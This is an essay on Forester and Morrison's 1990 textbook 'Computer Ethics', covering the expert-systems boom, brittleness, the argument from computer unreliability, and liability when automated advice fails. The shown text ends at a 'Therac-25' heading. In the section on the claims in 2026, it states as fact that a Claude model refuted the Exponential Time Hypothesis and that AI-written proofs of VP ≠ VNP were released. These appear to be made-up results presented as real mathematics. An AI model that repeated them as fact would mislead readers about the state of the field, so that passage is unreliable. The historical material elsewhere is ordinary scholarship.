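# Perry Morrison and Tom Forester on the limits of artificial intelligence and expert systems

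## The authors, their book and the expert-systems boom

Tom Forester and Perry Morrison taught computing at Australian universities and together wrote *Computer Ethics: Cautionary Tales and Ethical Dilemmas in Computing*, a textbook about the harm computers do when they fail or people misuse them. It appeared in 1990, near the end of a commercial boom in artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known product of that boom was the expert system, a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying stored rules taken from human experts. One of the book's eight chapters covers AI and expert systems, and it ends with a section on "the limits of hype".

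When the book came out, Forester taught in the School of Computing and Information Technology at Griffith University in Queensland and had written or edited six books on technology and society. Morrison was Lecturer in Computing at the University of New England in New South Wales. These details come from the dust jacket, which Meyer (1990), in *Summary of "Computer Ethics" (book)*, copied out with the table of contents for an electronic newsletter. The book grew out of their work with computer science students, and nearly every chapter closes with suggestions for discussion. Thomas, in *Review of Computer Ethics*, admired the wealth of press and other reports behind it, noted that most of the examples were American, and thought it read like a novel. Morrison had moved to Singapore by the time of the second edition, Forester and Morrison (1993), *Computer Ethics*, and its publisher described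 Morrison as a lecturer in psychology at the National University there.

Blackwell in Oxford and the MIT Press in the United States published the first edition (1990), which has 193 pages. After an introduction, it has chapters on crime by computer, the illegal copying of software, hackers and viruses, systems that fail, threats to privacy, AI and expert systems, and the effect of computers on work. An appendix covers "Star Wars", the American plan for a missile shield. The MIT Press published the 347-page second edition in December 1993, though libraries catalogue it as Forester and Morrison (1994), *Computer Ethics*.

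The AI chapter has seven headings before its discussion questions. The first two cover what AI is and what intelligence is, and the next three cover expert systems, legal problems and newer developments. The last two are "Ethical issues: is AI a proper goal?" and "Conclusion: the limits of hype". The contents list of the second edition shows that Forester and Morrison added or renamed sections in every chapter except this one, which keeps its 1990 headings. They may well have revised the text, but they evidently saw no need to reorganize the argument. The headings show the order of that argument but little of its content, which has to come from later readers who quoted the book. It therefore matters whether those readers were quoting Forester and Morrison's own words or someone else's.

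### How an expert system works

The Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems* (1983), a briefing for the foundation's members, described expert systems as programs that help with difficult decisions. Besides using facts, they "attempt to embody judgement, rules of thumb and human experience".

An expert system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which stores facts and if-then rules about a field, and an inference engine, which applies those rules to the case at hand. A knowledge engineer fills the knowledge base by interviewing experts and writing down what they know as rules. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems Wall*, the text of a 1985–86 exhibition, called the rules very explicit statements of human experts' reasoning. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher quoted in Processed World's otherwise hostile essay *Mind Games*, wrote in 1984 that most such programs held hundreds of these rules,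 which people had to extract painstakingly.

Choosing wine was a favourite demonstration. The museum's visitors could consult a wine adviser, and Teknowledge, one of the first companies to sell expert-system software, used one of about forty rules as its standard demo, as a financier who worked with the company recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories*. An invented rule of that kind might run:

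IF the main dish is fish AND the sauce is creamy, THEN recommend a full-bodied white wine.

Suppose a diner enters fish as the main dish. The inference engine searches the knowledge base for rules with a condition about the main dish and finds this rule. The first condition is met but the second is still unknown, so the program prompts the diner for the sauce, and the diner types "creamy". Both conditions are now met, and the engine adds the conclusion, a full-bodied white wine, to its list of facts about the meal. This new fact can satisfy a condition in another rule, perhaps one that picks a particular bottle according to the diner's budget. When no more rules apply, the program displays its advice. It can also display the rules it used if the diner wants to know the reason. Lenat counted this among the attractions of the method, because a doctor or an engineer could inspect the grounds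 for the advice and object to them.

The engine contains nothing about wine, so a company could sell it with an empty knowledge base, as a "shell", and leave customers to write rules for their own trade. Teknowledge's business began this way, with a shell derived from MYCIN, a program that gave advice on infectious diseases. Shells help to explain why investors expected so much. If the same engine could serve a hospital and a soup cannery, the market seemed to be limited only by the number of experts willing to be interviewed.

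### The optimists' case

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, was the most prominent advocate of expert systems. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented Japan's national programme to build computers for AI, begun in 1982, as a challenge that the United States had to meet. Publicity for the programme did much to set off the boom. Gaines, who helped found a series of workshops in the field, recalls in the retrospect *Knowledge Science and Technology* (2000) that the 1985 international AI conference had the air of a rock concert. More than 7,500 people came, and thousands tried to get into theatres that held 500 or fewer.

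The commercial case for expert systems was more sober than the mood surrounding them. Frederick Hayes-Roth, Teknowledge's chief scientist, told a business workshop in 1983 that expert systems matched or even exceeded human experts at complex tasks. According to Gaines, he also listed the circumstances in which a firm should want one, for instance when it cannot recruit or keep enough skilled people, or when a job requires more knowledge than training can reasonably give one person. These were sensible criteria that a manager could check. Hayes-Roth was less careful about the future. According to Processed World, he predicted that fully automated air-traffic control would arrive between 1990 and 2000.

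Market forecasters put figures on such hopes. One 1985 projection, which Gaines reprints, had the whole AI market growing from 719 that year to 4,245 in 1990, presumably in millions of dollars. The expert-systems part was to grow elevenfold, from 74 to 810. At about the same time, Processed World put the expected 1990 total at $2.8 billion, a third lower. So large a gap, for a date only a few years away, showed how uncertain the forecasts were.

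By 1988 the optimists had results to cite, which Feigenbaum, McCorduck and H. Penny Nii collected in *The Rise of the Expert Company*, a book of case studies from more than twenty companies. The Los Angeles Times' review, *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), accepted that AI was dramatically changing how some major American corporations worked. One specialist journal printed four reviews of the book together. The most favourable, in *Book Reviews*, credited the companies with order-of-magnitude gains in productivity and said every American corporate executive should read the book.

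The most striking figures came from the chemical company Du Pont. One of its executives told the book's authors that seventy expert systems in routine use had returned seven times their cost on average, and that a typical system took one person a month to build and saved $100,000 a year. In *The rise of the expert company*, a review of the book, the IBM researcher Cuff (1989) found these figures hard to ignore. Another reviewer, in *Book Reviews*, cited different figures from the same book, which put the estimated return from more than 200 systems at some ten million dollars over four years. The two sets of figures agree only loosely. Seventy systems saving $100,000 each would save seven million dollars in a single year, so either most of them were recent or the saving described as typical was higher than the average. And if Du Pont had built over 200 systems while seventy were in routine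 use, well over half were not in routine use. Even on the lower figures, the company gained from an inexpensive technique.

The book's larger problem is its choice of cases. Cuff complained that it reported no failures and cited an interview in which Feigenbaum said that the authors had wanted some negative stories but could find none. Cuff did not believe that none existed. The authors had interviewed people who championed successful systems, and companies like to look good in print. Cuff added that some prototypes at IBM, too, had never developed into anything useful. A harsher reviewer in *Book Reviews* wrote that for every system at work on a real problem there were many that were at best demonstrators, and admitted being tempted to say fifty. That figure was a guess by someone who worked in the field, but readers could not make a better estimate from a book that reported no failures.

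### The charge of hype

According to *The Limits of Hype*, a page of a student project at Swarthmore College that borrows its title from the chapter's last heading, Forester and Morrison said that AI had been prone to exaggerated claims and predictions from its beginnings, more so than most other fields. The students also credit them with the phrase "wall of pro-AI propaganda". The phrase presumably comes from the 1994 edition, which the project's *Bibliography* lists, but the attribution relies on the students' account. The students add that the propaganda benefited AI researchers by bringing them a stream of money, and they call the comparison of AI to snake oil the boldest form of the charge. It is uncertain whether Forester and Morrison went as far as either remark.

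The students illustrate the charge with forecasts they chose themselves, including one from 1999, years after the second edition. In one of two famous older forecasts, Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in 1957 that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Gaines denies that Deep Blue's massive search on special hardware was an AI approach, but Simon had specified only a digital computer, so he was right about the event even though he was badly wrong about the date.

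The other forecast, attributed to Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1970, was that a machine would have the general intelligence of a human being in three to eight years. This supports the charge less well than Simon's prediction does. It comes from a journalist's article in *Life* magazine, and Minsky later said the journalist had misquoted him, whereas Simon made his prediction to an audience of specialists and stood by it.

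Forester returned to the subject without Morrison in November 1991, in the opening address to a conference in Zurich. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that campaigns for civil liberties in computing, printed the address, *Megatrends or Megamistakes* (Forester 1992), a year later. It compared two decades of predictions about information technology with what had happened. Analysts had expected more than 250,000 industrial robots in the United States by 1990; there were 37,000, and owners had already sent some of those to training centres and scrap dealers. Worldwide robot sales had peaked in 1987. General Motors had wasted millions by automating too early, and robot makers had gone bankrupt, "victims of their own exaggerated claims". Forester concluded that computers had proved to be useful tools but had not transformed society.

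The address touches on expert systems once. Manufacturers had hoped to link all their machines into a single automated factory, and Forester observed that this would mean encoding all the relevant expertise of managers in devices that then ran the plant without human intervention. He called that "somewhat unlikely in the short term", a milder judgment than his remarks on robots. He was not against making machines more useful to thought. He said, in a passage preserved in Elon University's database of old predictions, that the world had plenty of information technology and perhaps needed more "intelligence technology" to make sense of what it stored.

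Forester relied on two other writers to explain the failures. Schnaars reviewed American technology forecasts from the 1960s and found that the best set was right about 15 per cent of the time, because the forecasters had let technological wonder carry them away. Brody checked market research firms' claims about robots, AI, videotex and other products, and found gross exaggeration in almost every case, sometimes by a factor of hundreds. The firms had taken most of their information from inventors and vendors. This is a better explanation than a wall of propaganda, since it doesn't require anyone to have lied. Analysts ask the people who know a product best, who are also the people selling it. *The Rise of the Expert Company* got much of its material in the same way.

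Brody's findings also weaken part of the charge against AI. If forecasters exaggerated the market for nearly everything electronic, AI was one case among many. To claim that AI was more prone to exaggeration than most other fields requires a comparison that Forester does not make in his address. Counting failures at a single date can also mislead. In the same address, Forester called home banking a flop and home shopping a miserable failure, but both later became common.

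### XCON and the fall of the market

The strongest reply to the charge was a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' computer orders. For each order of a VAX machine, people had to list a complete set of compatible parts from tens of thousands of components, and they often made mistakes. Digital had tried to write conventional programs for the task and failed. In 1978 it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, whose program, first called R1 and later XCON, went into service in 1981, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. It grew to about 2,500 rules. By 1986 it had processed some 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and *Time* put the saving at $25 million a year. Much of the saving came from simple changes, such as no longer giving customers free parts to make up for a technician's mistake.

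XCON showed that an expert system could do valuable work at scale for years. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by the company's own team, draws on a decade of experience with XCON and its successors. The task was also unusually well suited to an expert system, because Digital made the parts and knew which ones fitted, and mistakes soon came to light when someone tried to assemble the machine. *Processed World* remarked that the celebrated systems all dealt with factual, technical matters, far from the ambiguities of social life. According to *Time*, XCON was for several years the only system in commercial use by which other companies could gauge the technology. A great many investment plans therefore relied on one favourable case. Another standard example, the geological adviser PROSPECTOR, had been famous for discovering a deposit of molybdenum until *Fortune*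 reported that people had made the initial discovery and the program had found more ore later.

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Roger Schank and others warned business that enthusiasm had got out of control and that an "AI winter" of lost confidence and funding could follow. Special computers for running AI programs were the largest item in the 1985 market projection, at 1,570 of the 4,245 expected for 1990. Lisp Machines, Inc., which a group from MIT had set up to build such computers, went bankrupt in 1987. The market never reached the forecast revenues. When Gaines looked back in 2000, the exhibition floors of the AI conferences had almost emptied, and most of the companies on a well-known list of shell vendors no longer existed. Teknowledge had about fifty employees and revenue of $12 million, against the $3 million to $6 million it had expected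 in 1983. Gaines reckoned that this growth barely kept pace with inflation.

Gaines nevertheless refused to conclude that the critics had been right. Many rule-based programs had survived under other names. Software companies built the same methods into ordinary business databases and called the contents "business rules". Gaines cites the British AI pioneer Donald Michie's observation that people stop calling a program intelligent once they understand how it solves a problem. Counting AI companies therefore understates how widely the technique survived, although it is still a fair test of the forecasts, which were about sales. Some expert systems also continued to do what Hayes-Roth had promised in 1983. At a fermentation plant of the drug company Eli Lilly, engineers built one to analyze the same data as a specialist named Phil, and within a few weeks Phil was satisfied that it reliably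 reached the same conclusions he did. It saved him forty hours a month, and it paged him or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or could not reach a confident conclusion about a fermentor.

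## Machine judgement and the brittleness of expert systems

The fermentation program at Eli Lilly paged a person when it could not reach a confident conclusion. Critics of expert systems worried more about programs that reached wrong conclusions with confidence, and about decisions that no program should make. Their debate often failed to separate three claims: that computers cannot exercise judgement, that people should not hand certain decisions to them even if they can, and that they fail too often for anyone to trust them with such decisions. Forester and Morrison made the claim about failure in a journal article of June 1990. In their book, they raise the purpose of AI only as a question, in the heading "Ethical issues: is AI a proper goal?". The claim that computers cannot judge came chiefly from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, and attributing it to Forester and Morrison would be guesswork.

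### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, who taught operations research there, denied that a knowledge engineer could write down what an expert knows. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. A learner driver follows rules that a computer could also follow, such as changing gear at a given speed. With practice the driver responds to things no instructor put into a rule, like the sound of the engine, and eventually slows for a wet bend without working anything out. On this account, experts no longer follow rules. When a knowledge engineer presses them for rules, they recall the ones they learned as students, so the program has only a student's knowledge. The brothers therefore expected that expert systems could become competent but would never match experts.

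Part of their evidence was an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which suggests that strong play does not need conscious calculation. But the experiment tested only one player, and the brain may apply rules the player is unaware of. Even if skill involves no rules, a machine might acquire it from examples, as neural networks do by adjusting numerical connections until their outputs fit. The brothers took neural networks seriously in a 1988 essay, but they doubted that a network would generalize as people do unless it shared human needs and had a humanlike body.

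The best contrary evidence of the period came from MYCIN, the infectious-disease program. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Victor Yu and colleagues (1979) collected ten prescriptions for each of ten patients with meningitis. One came from MYCIN, five from specialists on the Stanford faculty, and one each from a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from outside Stanford then judged the prescriptions without knowing which were MYCIN's.

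The judges found MYCIN's advice acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65 per cent. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent, and the student scored 30. A lead of two ratings over the best specialist is too small to show that MYCIN was better, but a program with only a student's knowledge should have scored much lower. The judges also rated the best specialist's prescriptions unacceptable 37.5 per cent of the time, so expert opinion was a less settled standard than either side in the debate tended to assume. All ten patients, however, had a disease that MYCIN's makers had prepared it for.

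### A worked example

Brittleness is the tendency of a system to fail badly, often without warning, on cases its makers did not foresee. Suppose a program for skin diseases contains two invented rules in MYCIN's style:

IF there are reddish spots AND they cover much of the body, THEN the disease is measles (0.6).

IF the spots began in one place AND later spread, THEN the disease is measles (0.4).

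The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly an expert thinks the evidence supports the conclusion. In MYCIN's scheme 1 stands for certainty. When two rules support the same conclusion, the program uses the second to remove part of the doubt that the first leaves:

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result. For a child with a spreading rash, measles is a reasonable suggestion, though 0.76 is probably too high. Spots that spread often end up covering much of the body, so the program partly counts the same fact twice.

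The AI researcher Doug Lenat liked to imagine someone consulting a skin-disease program about a rusty old car. The car has reddish spots that began in one place and spread over much of its body. It meets the conditions of both rules, so the program reports measles at 0.76, exactly as it did for the child. The program has worked as designed, and its rules are sound for patients, but its knowledge base contains nothing about patients being alive, because no expert ever needed to mention it. The certainty factor doesn't reveal the mistake, because it measures how strongly the rules support a diagnosis, not whether they apply to the case. Lenat thought the solution was to give programs an enormous store of common sense, and in 1984 he began the Cyc project to write one.

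In 1984 John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, described a worrying case involving the medical expert system MYCIN. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of cholera long before the treatment ended. MYCIN's makers had assumed that its user would be a doctor, who would know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

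*There will always be another moonrise*, an Edinburgh article on computerized missile warning, argues from such cases that automated decisions cannot be infallible, because a computer's judgement is reliable only if its makers have covered every case beforehand. People do not foresee everything either, but they can use knowledge from outside the task. The title refers to a false alert in October 1960, when radar signals echoed off the moon and set off the American warning system. Officers doubted the alarm partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time, a fact no designer would have thought to include in a radar program.

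### Decisions that computers should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised an objection that would apply even to a program that was never brittle. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed when some psychiatrists took the idea of automated therapy seriously. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which draws on a person's values and experience of life. Sentencing a criminal and treating a troubled patient both involve choice. Weizenbaum held that people should not give such work to computers, even if computers could do it. McCarthy replied in a review that using a program as a psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people. They disagreed about whether good results are enough to justify using a computer, and better programs cannot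 settle that.

A British working party chaired by the philosopher Margaret Boden held a view close to Weizenbaum's on therapy but did not share his hostility to the technology. It recommended that expert systems complement workers rather than replace them, and thought it undesirable for computers to replace people in work that should involve respect, empathy or love. It also wanted the government to apply expert systems to health care, according to a summary in the RISKS Digest (1990), an electronic forum on computer failures.

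Forester and Morrison's heading may instead concern whether anyone should try to build a mind, since a "proper goal" is something researchers pursue. LaChat, writing from a theological school in Ohio, had considered this question in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, where he compared creating an artificial person to a medical experiment on a human subject. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, looked at how people might misuse particular applications, including expert systems. The heading fits either concern and does not reveal Forester and Morrison's answer. Readers need the article itself for a definite recommendation about where to use computers.

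### The argument from unreliability

"Computer Unreliability and Social Vulnerability" appeared in the journal *Futures* in June 1990, and a Brazilian journal printed a translation, *A insegurança do computador e a vulnerabilidade social*, the following year. The article covers digital computers in general but discusses AI through the case of Julie Engle, who died after an automated dispensing machine prescribed an overdose of painkiller. Forester and Morrison described the machine as a fairly simple AI system and asked what might happen with the really complex ones then planned. Pete Mellor, a reliability specialist at City University in London, summarized and criticized the article in the RISKS Digest that August.

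The argument begins with how digital machines fail. A computer passes through a long series of separate internal states, each dependent on the one before, so a single wrong state can lead to erratic behaviour or total failure. Most analogue devices change smoothly, and a small fault usually produces a small error. Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, gives the example of a hospital computer in Washington that counted the days since 1 January 1900 in a unit of memory that could hold no number above 32,767. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768 and the entire system broke down. By contrast, when a car's odometer runs out of digits, it returns to zero and the car keeps going.

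Several engineers doubted that analogue machines were any safer. One wrote in the RISKS Digest that a failed component can change an analogue circuit's output just as drastically, and another mentioned the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which shook itself to pieces in 1940. A more serious objection is that a computer can fail totally without causing an accident if something else takes over. In the summer of 1989, software faults blanked instrument displays eleven times on three British Airways aircraft. In three of these incidents, all four displays failed and the pilots flew on standby instruments until the displays came back, according to a newspaper report reprinted in the RISKS Digest.

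Those incidents support what Forester and Morrison wrote about the computers, but not what they wrote about the aircraft. The incidents also show the limits of redundancy. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, explained in the RISKS Digest that simple duplication protects well against parts wearing out but less well against design mistakes. Four displays with the same design fault can fail together. The standby instruments kept working, presumably because they did not share the fault.

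Engineers can also design for graceful degradation, in which a system loses part of its work and carries on with the rest. According to Bellovin (2015), a telephone switch drops any call that seems to have gone wrong, and the caller tries again. Bellovin calls the precautions "hideously expensive". They also depend on no single call being important, so a hospital could not treat its patients the same way. Mellor's synopsis contains no reply by Forester and Morrison on backups or graceful degradation.

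The second premise is that nobody can test a complex program thoroughly. Forester and Morrison imagined a system that monitors 100 on-off signals. These can combine in 2^100 ways, or about 1.27 × 10^30, and trying them all at a trillion tests a second would take some forty billion years. They then multiplied the total by an assumed 10,000 paths through the program. Mellor rejected that step, because many combinations send a program down the same path, but agreed that exhaustive testing is impossible. He argued that engineers don't need it, because they can test a realistic sample and measure how often the program fails, and modest reliability is good enough for many purposes.

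The premise does hold for life-critical applications, in which a failure can kill or injure people, although the arithmetic that Forester and Morrison offered for it is unsound. *Accidents waiting to happen* (1995), in Times Higher Education, said that safety standards can demand no more than one failure in a billion hours (114,000 years), whereas testing seems able to achieve only about one in ten thousand hours (fourteen months). Mellor, too, thought it impossible to assess software to the stricter standard.

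Morrison and Forester argued that disciplined programming and better tools would not bring a tenfold improvement, and that attempts to repair programs often introduced new errors. Mathematical proof worked only for small programs, and it showed only that a program matched its specification, so it did not cover situations the specification left out. This is where the article comes closest to the idea of brittleness, because a warning program could match its specification and still mistake the moon for an attack. Even proof of a match with the specification was hard to get. That summer the RISKS Digest reprinted a report that consultants for NASA had found that the British defence ministry's Viper chip was not formally verified, although its promoters had sold it as verified.

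Forester and Morrison concluded that computers "should not be entrusted with life-critical applications now", and that they should be in future only if their reliability improved dramatically. Their objection is provisional, unlike Weizenbaum's, which would hold however reliable computers became.

Even if both premises are true, the recommendation follows only if people or simpler machines would do better. David Gillespie made this objection in the RISKS Digest the day after Mellor's synopsis appeared. He argued that air-traffic control is dangerous because it is complex, and that people switched to computers because humans were even less reliable in very large systems. *Moths to the Flame* describes control without computers in 1956, when pilots periodically called in their positions and ground stations relayed them by telephone. Two airliners that left Los Angeles under this system on 30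 June collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard.

One collision does not give an error rate for human controllers, just as a collection of computer disasters does not give one for software. Maner complained that the horror stories used in teaching computer ethics were mostly rare and extreme cases. Leveson gave the best reply to Gillespie, although she was not defending the ban. She preferred components with known failure rates to ones whose unknown rates might be lower but might also be higher. On that view, the makers of the software must produce the evidence, and in 1990 they could not. Mellor agreed with much of the article but wondered whether its conclusion was too strong.

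### The claims in 2026

Engineers did not adopt the ban. *The Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems* reported that the use of safety-critical software was increasing rapidly, and computers now help fly airliners and regulate heartbeats. Commercial flying became much safer over the same decades. Computers deserve only part of the credit, but the record is hard to reconcile with keeping them out of every life-critical application. The demand for evidence before use has held up better. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor. Leveson wrote in 1990 that the basic goal of system safety was to eliminate single failures with unacceptable consequences.

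Methods for proving programs correct have also advanced. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, matched its specification. Forester and Morrison's other reservation still holds, and it applies more strongly to language models, because nobody knows how to write a complete specification of good advice.

The claim that computers cannot do what experts do has fared worst. On October 16, 2026 an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had long used to argue that other problems were hard. Anthropic reported the result that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson described in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*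 (November 2026). That conjecture, about the limits of algebraic computation, had been open since the late 1970s. No knowledge engineer could have got these results by interviewing experts, because no expert had them. The Dreyfuses were right that collecting experts' rules was a poor route to expertise, but wrong to doubt that a machine without a human body could get there another way, at least in mathematics.

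Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a finished proof line by line. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models relied on first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. The results reflect one employer's standard, and models are improving quickly. Still, the weaknesses are in judging what matters, which is closer than theorem proving to what the Dreyfuses meant by expertise.

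Weizenbaum's claim does not predict what computers will be able to do, so no proof or benchmark can refute it. It has become more pressing as programs have improved, because people are more tempted to entrust a patient or a defendant to a program that does the job well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists the question of when people may responsibly give up decisions to computers as one of its field's three main lines of inquiry.

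A current language model would not diagnose a car with measles, but brittleness has survived in a less absurd form. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Maxime Griot and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models multiple-choice medical questions, including some with the correct answer removed and some about an organ that does not exist. The models did well on ordinary questions but consistently failed to recognize the limits of their knowledge, and they answered confidently when every option was wrong. Those models are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better. The test is still the right one to repeat, because a doctor cannot tell from a high score on ordinary cases, like MYCIN's on meningitis, when to stop relying on the program.

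## Who is responsible when automated advice fails

The AI chapter has a section on "Legal problems", which suggests that Forester and Morrison thought expert systems raised legal questions of their own, but the heading doesn't show whom they wanted to hold liable. Meyer's copy of the contents list also includes a section on "Warranties and disclaimers" in the chapter on unreliable computers, a heading that Forester and Morrison dropped from the second edition. Lawyers and programmers writing in the same years made fuller arguments, and one of their standard examples was a doctor who follows a program's wrong advice.

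### One patient and five candidates

Suppose that a hospital buys an expert system that recommends antibiotics. The case is invented, and so is the rule that causes the trouble:

IF the infection is severe AND gentamicin kills the bacteria, THEN give gentamicin at the standard dose.

Gentamicin can destroy hearing if too much builds up in the body, which relies on the kidneys to remove it. This patient's kidneys are failing, but the program never prompts for kidney function. A doctor on the night shift follows its advice, and after a week of standard doses the patient is permanently deaf.

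The expert who supplied the rule knew to lower the dose for patients with kidney disease, but did so out of habit and never mentioned it in the interviews, because any specialist would take it for granted. The expert could have caught the omission by reading the finished rule. The knowledge engineer had no medical training and could not have noticed the omission, but could have asked when the rule should not apply or shown it to a second specialist. The vendor knew which kinds of patient it had tested the program on, and could have included people with kidney disease or warned that it had not.

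The hospital knew that tired junior doctors would use the program at night, and it could have required a pharmacist to check each dose. The doctor was the only one of the five who saw the patient, and could have ordered a blood test or looked the drug up. Any of the five could have prevented the injury fairly easily, but the person who knew the missing fact never met the patient.

Small changes to the story can change who is to blame. In 1989 the Council for Science and Society, a British charity, published a report on such systems by the working party that Margaret Boden chaired. Tebbutt (1989), in *Expert systems present a moral maze*, summarized the report's list of ways they fail. The stored information or the rules may be wrong, the program may mishandle an unexpected input, or the people it affects may not share the values built into it. The user may also interpret a term differently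 from the way the program uses it. If the doctor had answered yes to the program's question about whether the kidneys were "normal", meaning normal for a patient of eighty, the rule would have been sound, and the fault would lie in the wording of the question or in the hospital's training.

### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* explains that in many legal systems the patient has to prove that the practitioner was at fault, that harm occurred, and that the fault directly caused it. A judge compares the doctor with a "reasonably diligent" one in the same circumstances. Nobody has yet established what such a doctor would do with a new kind of program.

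The American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a question about kidneys would have cost the vendor $5,000, and leaving it out created a one-in-fifty chance of a $1 million injury, then P × L is $20,000 and the vendor was careless. Courts rarely have such figures. With software the hardest one to find is P, for the same reason that engineers could not certify programs for life-critical applications.

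A claim over a program's advice can fail because the plaintiff cannot prove causation. *Liability of Health Professionals Using Sensors, Telemedicine and Artificial Intelligence* describes an American lawsuit against a clinic and a doctor who had relied on heart-evaluation software. The plaintiff lost because there was no substantial evidence that the person who died would have acted differently without the clinic's involvement.

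Strict liability is legal responsibility for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. Under it, the deaf patient would not have to argue about what the vendor should have known. But it traditionally applies to products, while service providers are liable only for negligence. The lawyer Steven Frank explained in *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two* (1988) that courts make this distinction because they think sellers of products can better spread a loss over many customers by raising the price, and that it has little to do with danger.

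Software doesn't fit neatly into the category of product or service. Frank thought the classification should depend on how closely the supplier works with the customer. If the vendor built the antibiotic program for one hospital after months of interviews there, it supplied a service, and the patient must prove negligence. If it later sold the same program to three hundred hospitals, those look like product sales. Patients harmed by the same faulty rule could therefore have different legal positions depending on how many copies the vendor had sold.

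Frank expected the doctor to pay in either case. A doctor who blames the program admits letting a computer practise medicine, and a profession that keeps others out by law has to accept full responsibility for its misjudgments. The doctor could then try to recover the money from the vendor, but would probably have to prove negligence. Strict liability generally covers injury and damage to property, and the doctor has only lost money. A vendor that had tested the program with reasonable care and stated its limits would be hard to sue successfully. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the program was defective, since human doctors are allowed to be wrong as long as they are reasonable.

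The question later arose in an actual lawsuit in New Jersey. An obstetrician had used a computer program to decide what to prescribe for a young mother who wanted to lose weight, and the prescription killed her. According to Hatfield (2019), in *Professionally Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the courts still had to decide whether the doctor or the developers were at fault.

### The debate of 1987 to 1990

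Programmers argued about the same problem in the *RISKS-FORUM Digest* in December 1987. The discussion began with a personal finance program and the question "If an expert system gives bad advice, who can I sue?" Jerry Leichter found it disturbing that anyone thought this interesting, since it assumed that people should believe whatever a computer told them. William Swan answered with a story about a photocopier. Its built-in help was clear until the step for removing paper from the "duplexor", a word it never explained. A printed manual with no entry for the word would have been visibly incomplete, but the gap in the built-in help was hidden, as is the antibiotic program's gap about kidneys.

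George Cole, a lawyer, predicted that a plaintiff would sue everyone involved, because the law was unclear about who was liable. Dean Sutherland described a rule that made this sensible, though California had recently restricted it. If two defendants owed $10 million and the one who was 99 per cent to blame had only $10,000, the other had to pay the remaining $9,990,000. Under such a rule, a rich hospital is worth suing even if it was only slightly to blame.

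Cole's precedents had different outcomes. Insurance brokers sued IBM over a system it had sold them, and in 1982 an Illinois court rejected their claim that IBM had carelessly supplied false information. IBM had sold them tools for processing their own information. But in 1973 a court had allowed a Minnesota school district to sue a statistics bureau whose miscalculation left a school underinsured when it burned down. An expert system is hard to place between these cases because it is a tool that also supplies conclusions. Cole's full article appeared in *Computer/Law Journal*, Volume 10, Issue 2 (1990).

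William Brown asked readers to imagine an automated adviser that gave every night-shift doctor in an emergency room the knowledge of twenty specialists. The doctors would have no time to second-guess it, and sooner or later a patient would die because of its advice. But patients would also die if the hospital refused to buy it. Brown opposed both shielding vendors from all liability and making them pay for everything, and wanted juries to decide each case on its facts. That is fair to defendants, but it makes it hard for a hospital to predict its risk.

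Academic writers reached similar conclusions. Mykytyn and colleagues (1990), in *Expert Systems: A Question of Liability?*, argued that knowledge engineers, experts and users could all face legal scrutiny, and that courts might eventually treat expert systems as more than passive software. Cannataci (1989), in *Law, liability and expert systems*, thought legislators might want to restrict lawsuits over such systems.

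The Council for Science and Society was more concerned with prevention. Its thirteen recommendations included industry standards and codes of practice, and Tebbutt took from the report that a good system assists people without removing their responsibility. One of the report's reviewers in *Book Reviews* doubted that users could exercise that responsibility, because designers make these programs seem natural and human, which makes their mistakes more plausible. Lenat had counted a display of the program's reasoning as a safeguard, but this reviewer thought it would mostly reinforce the appearance of correctness, because few users could evaluate the reasoning. The gentamicin rule, for example, would look sensible when displayed.

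### Therac-25

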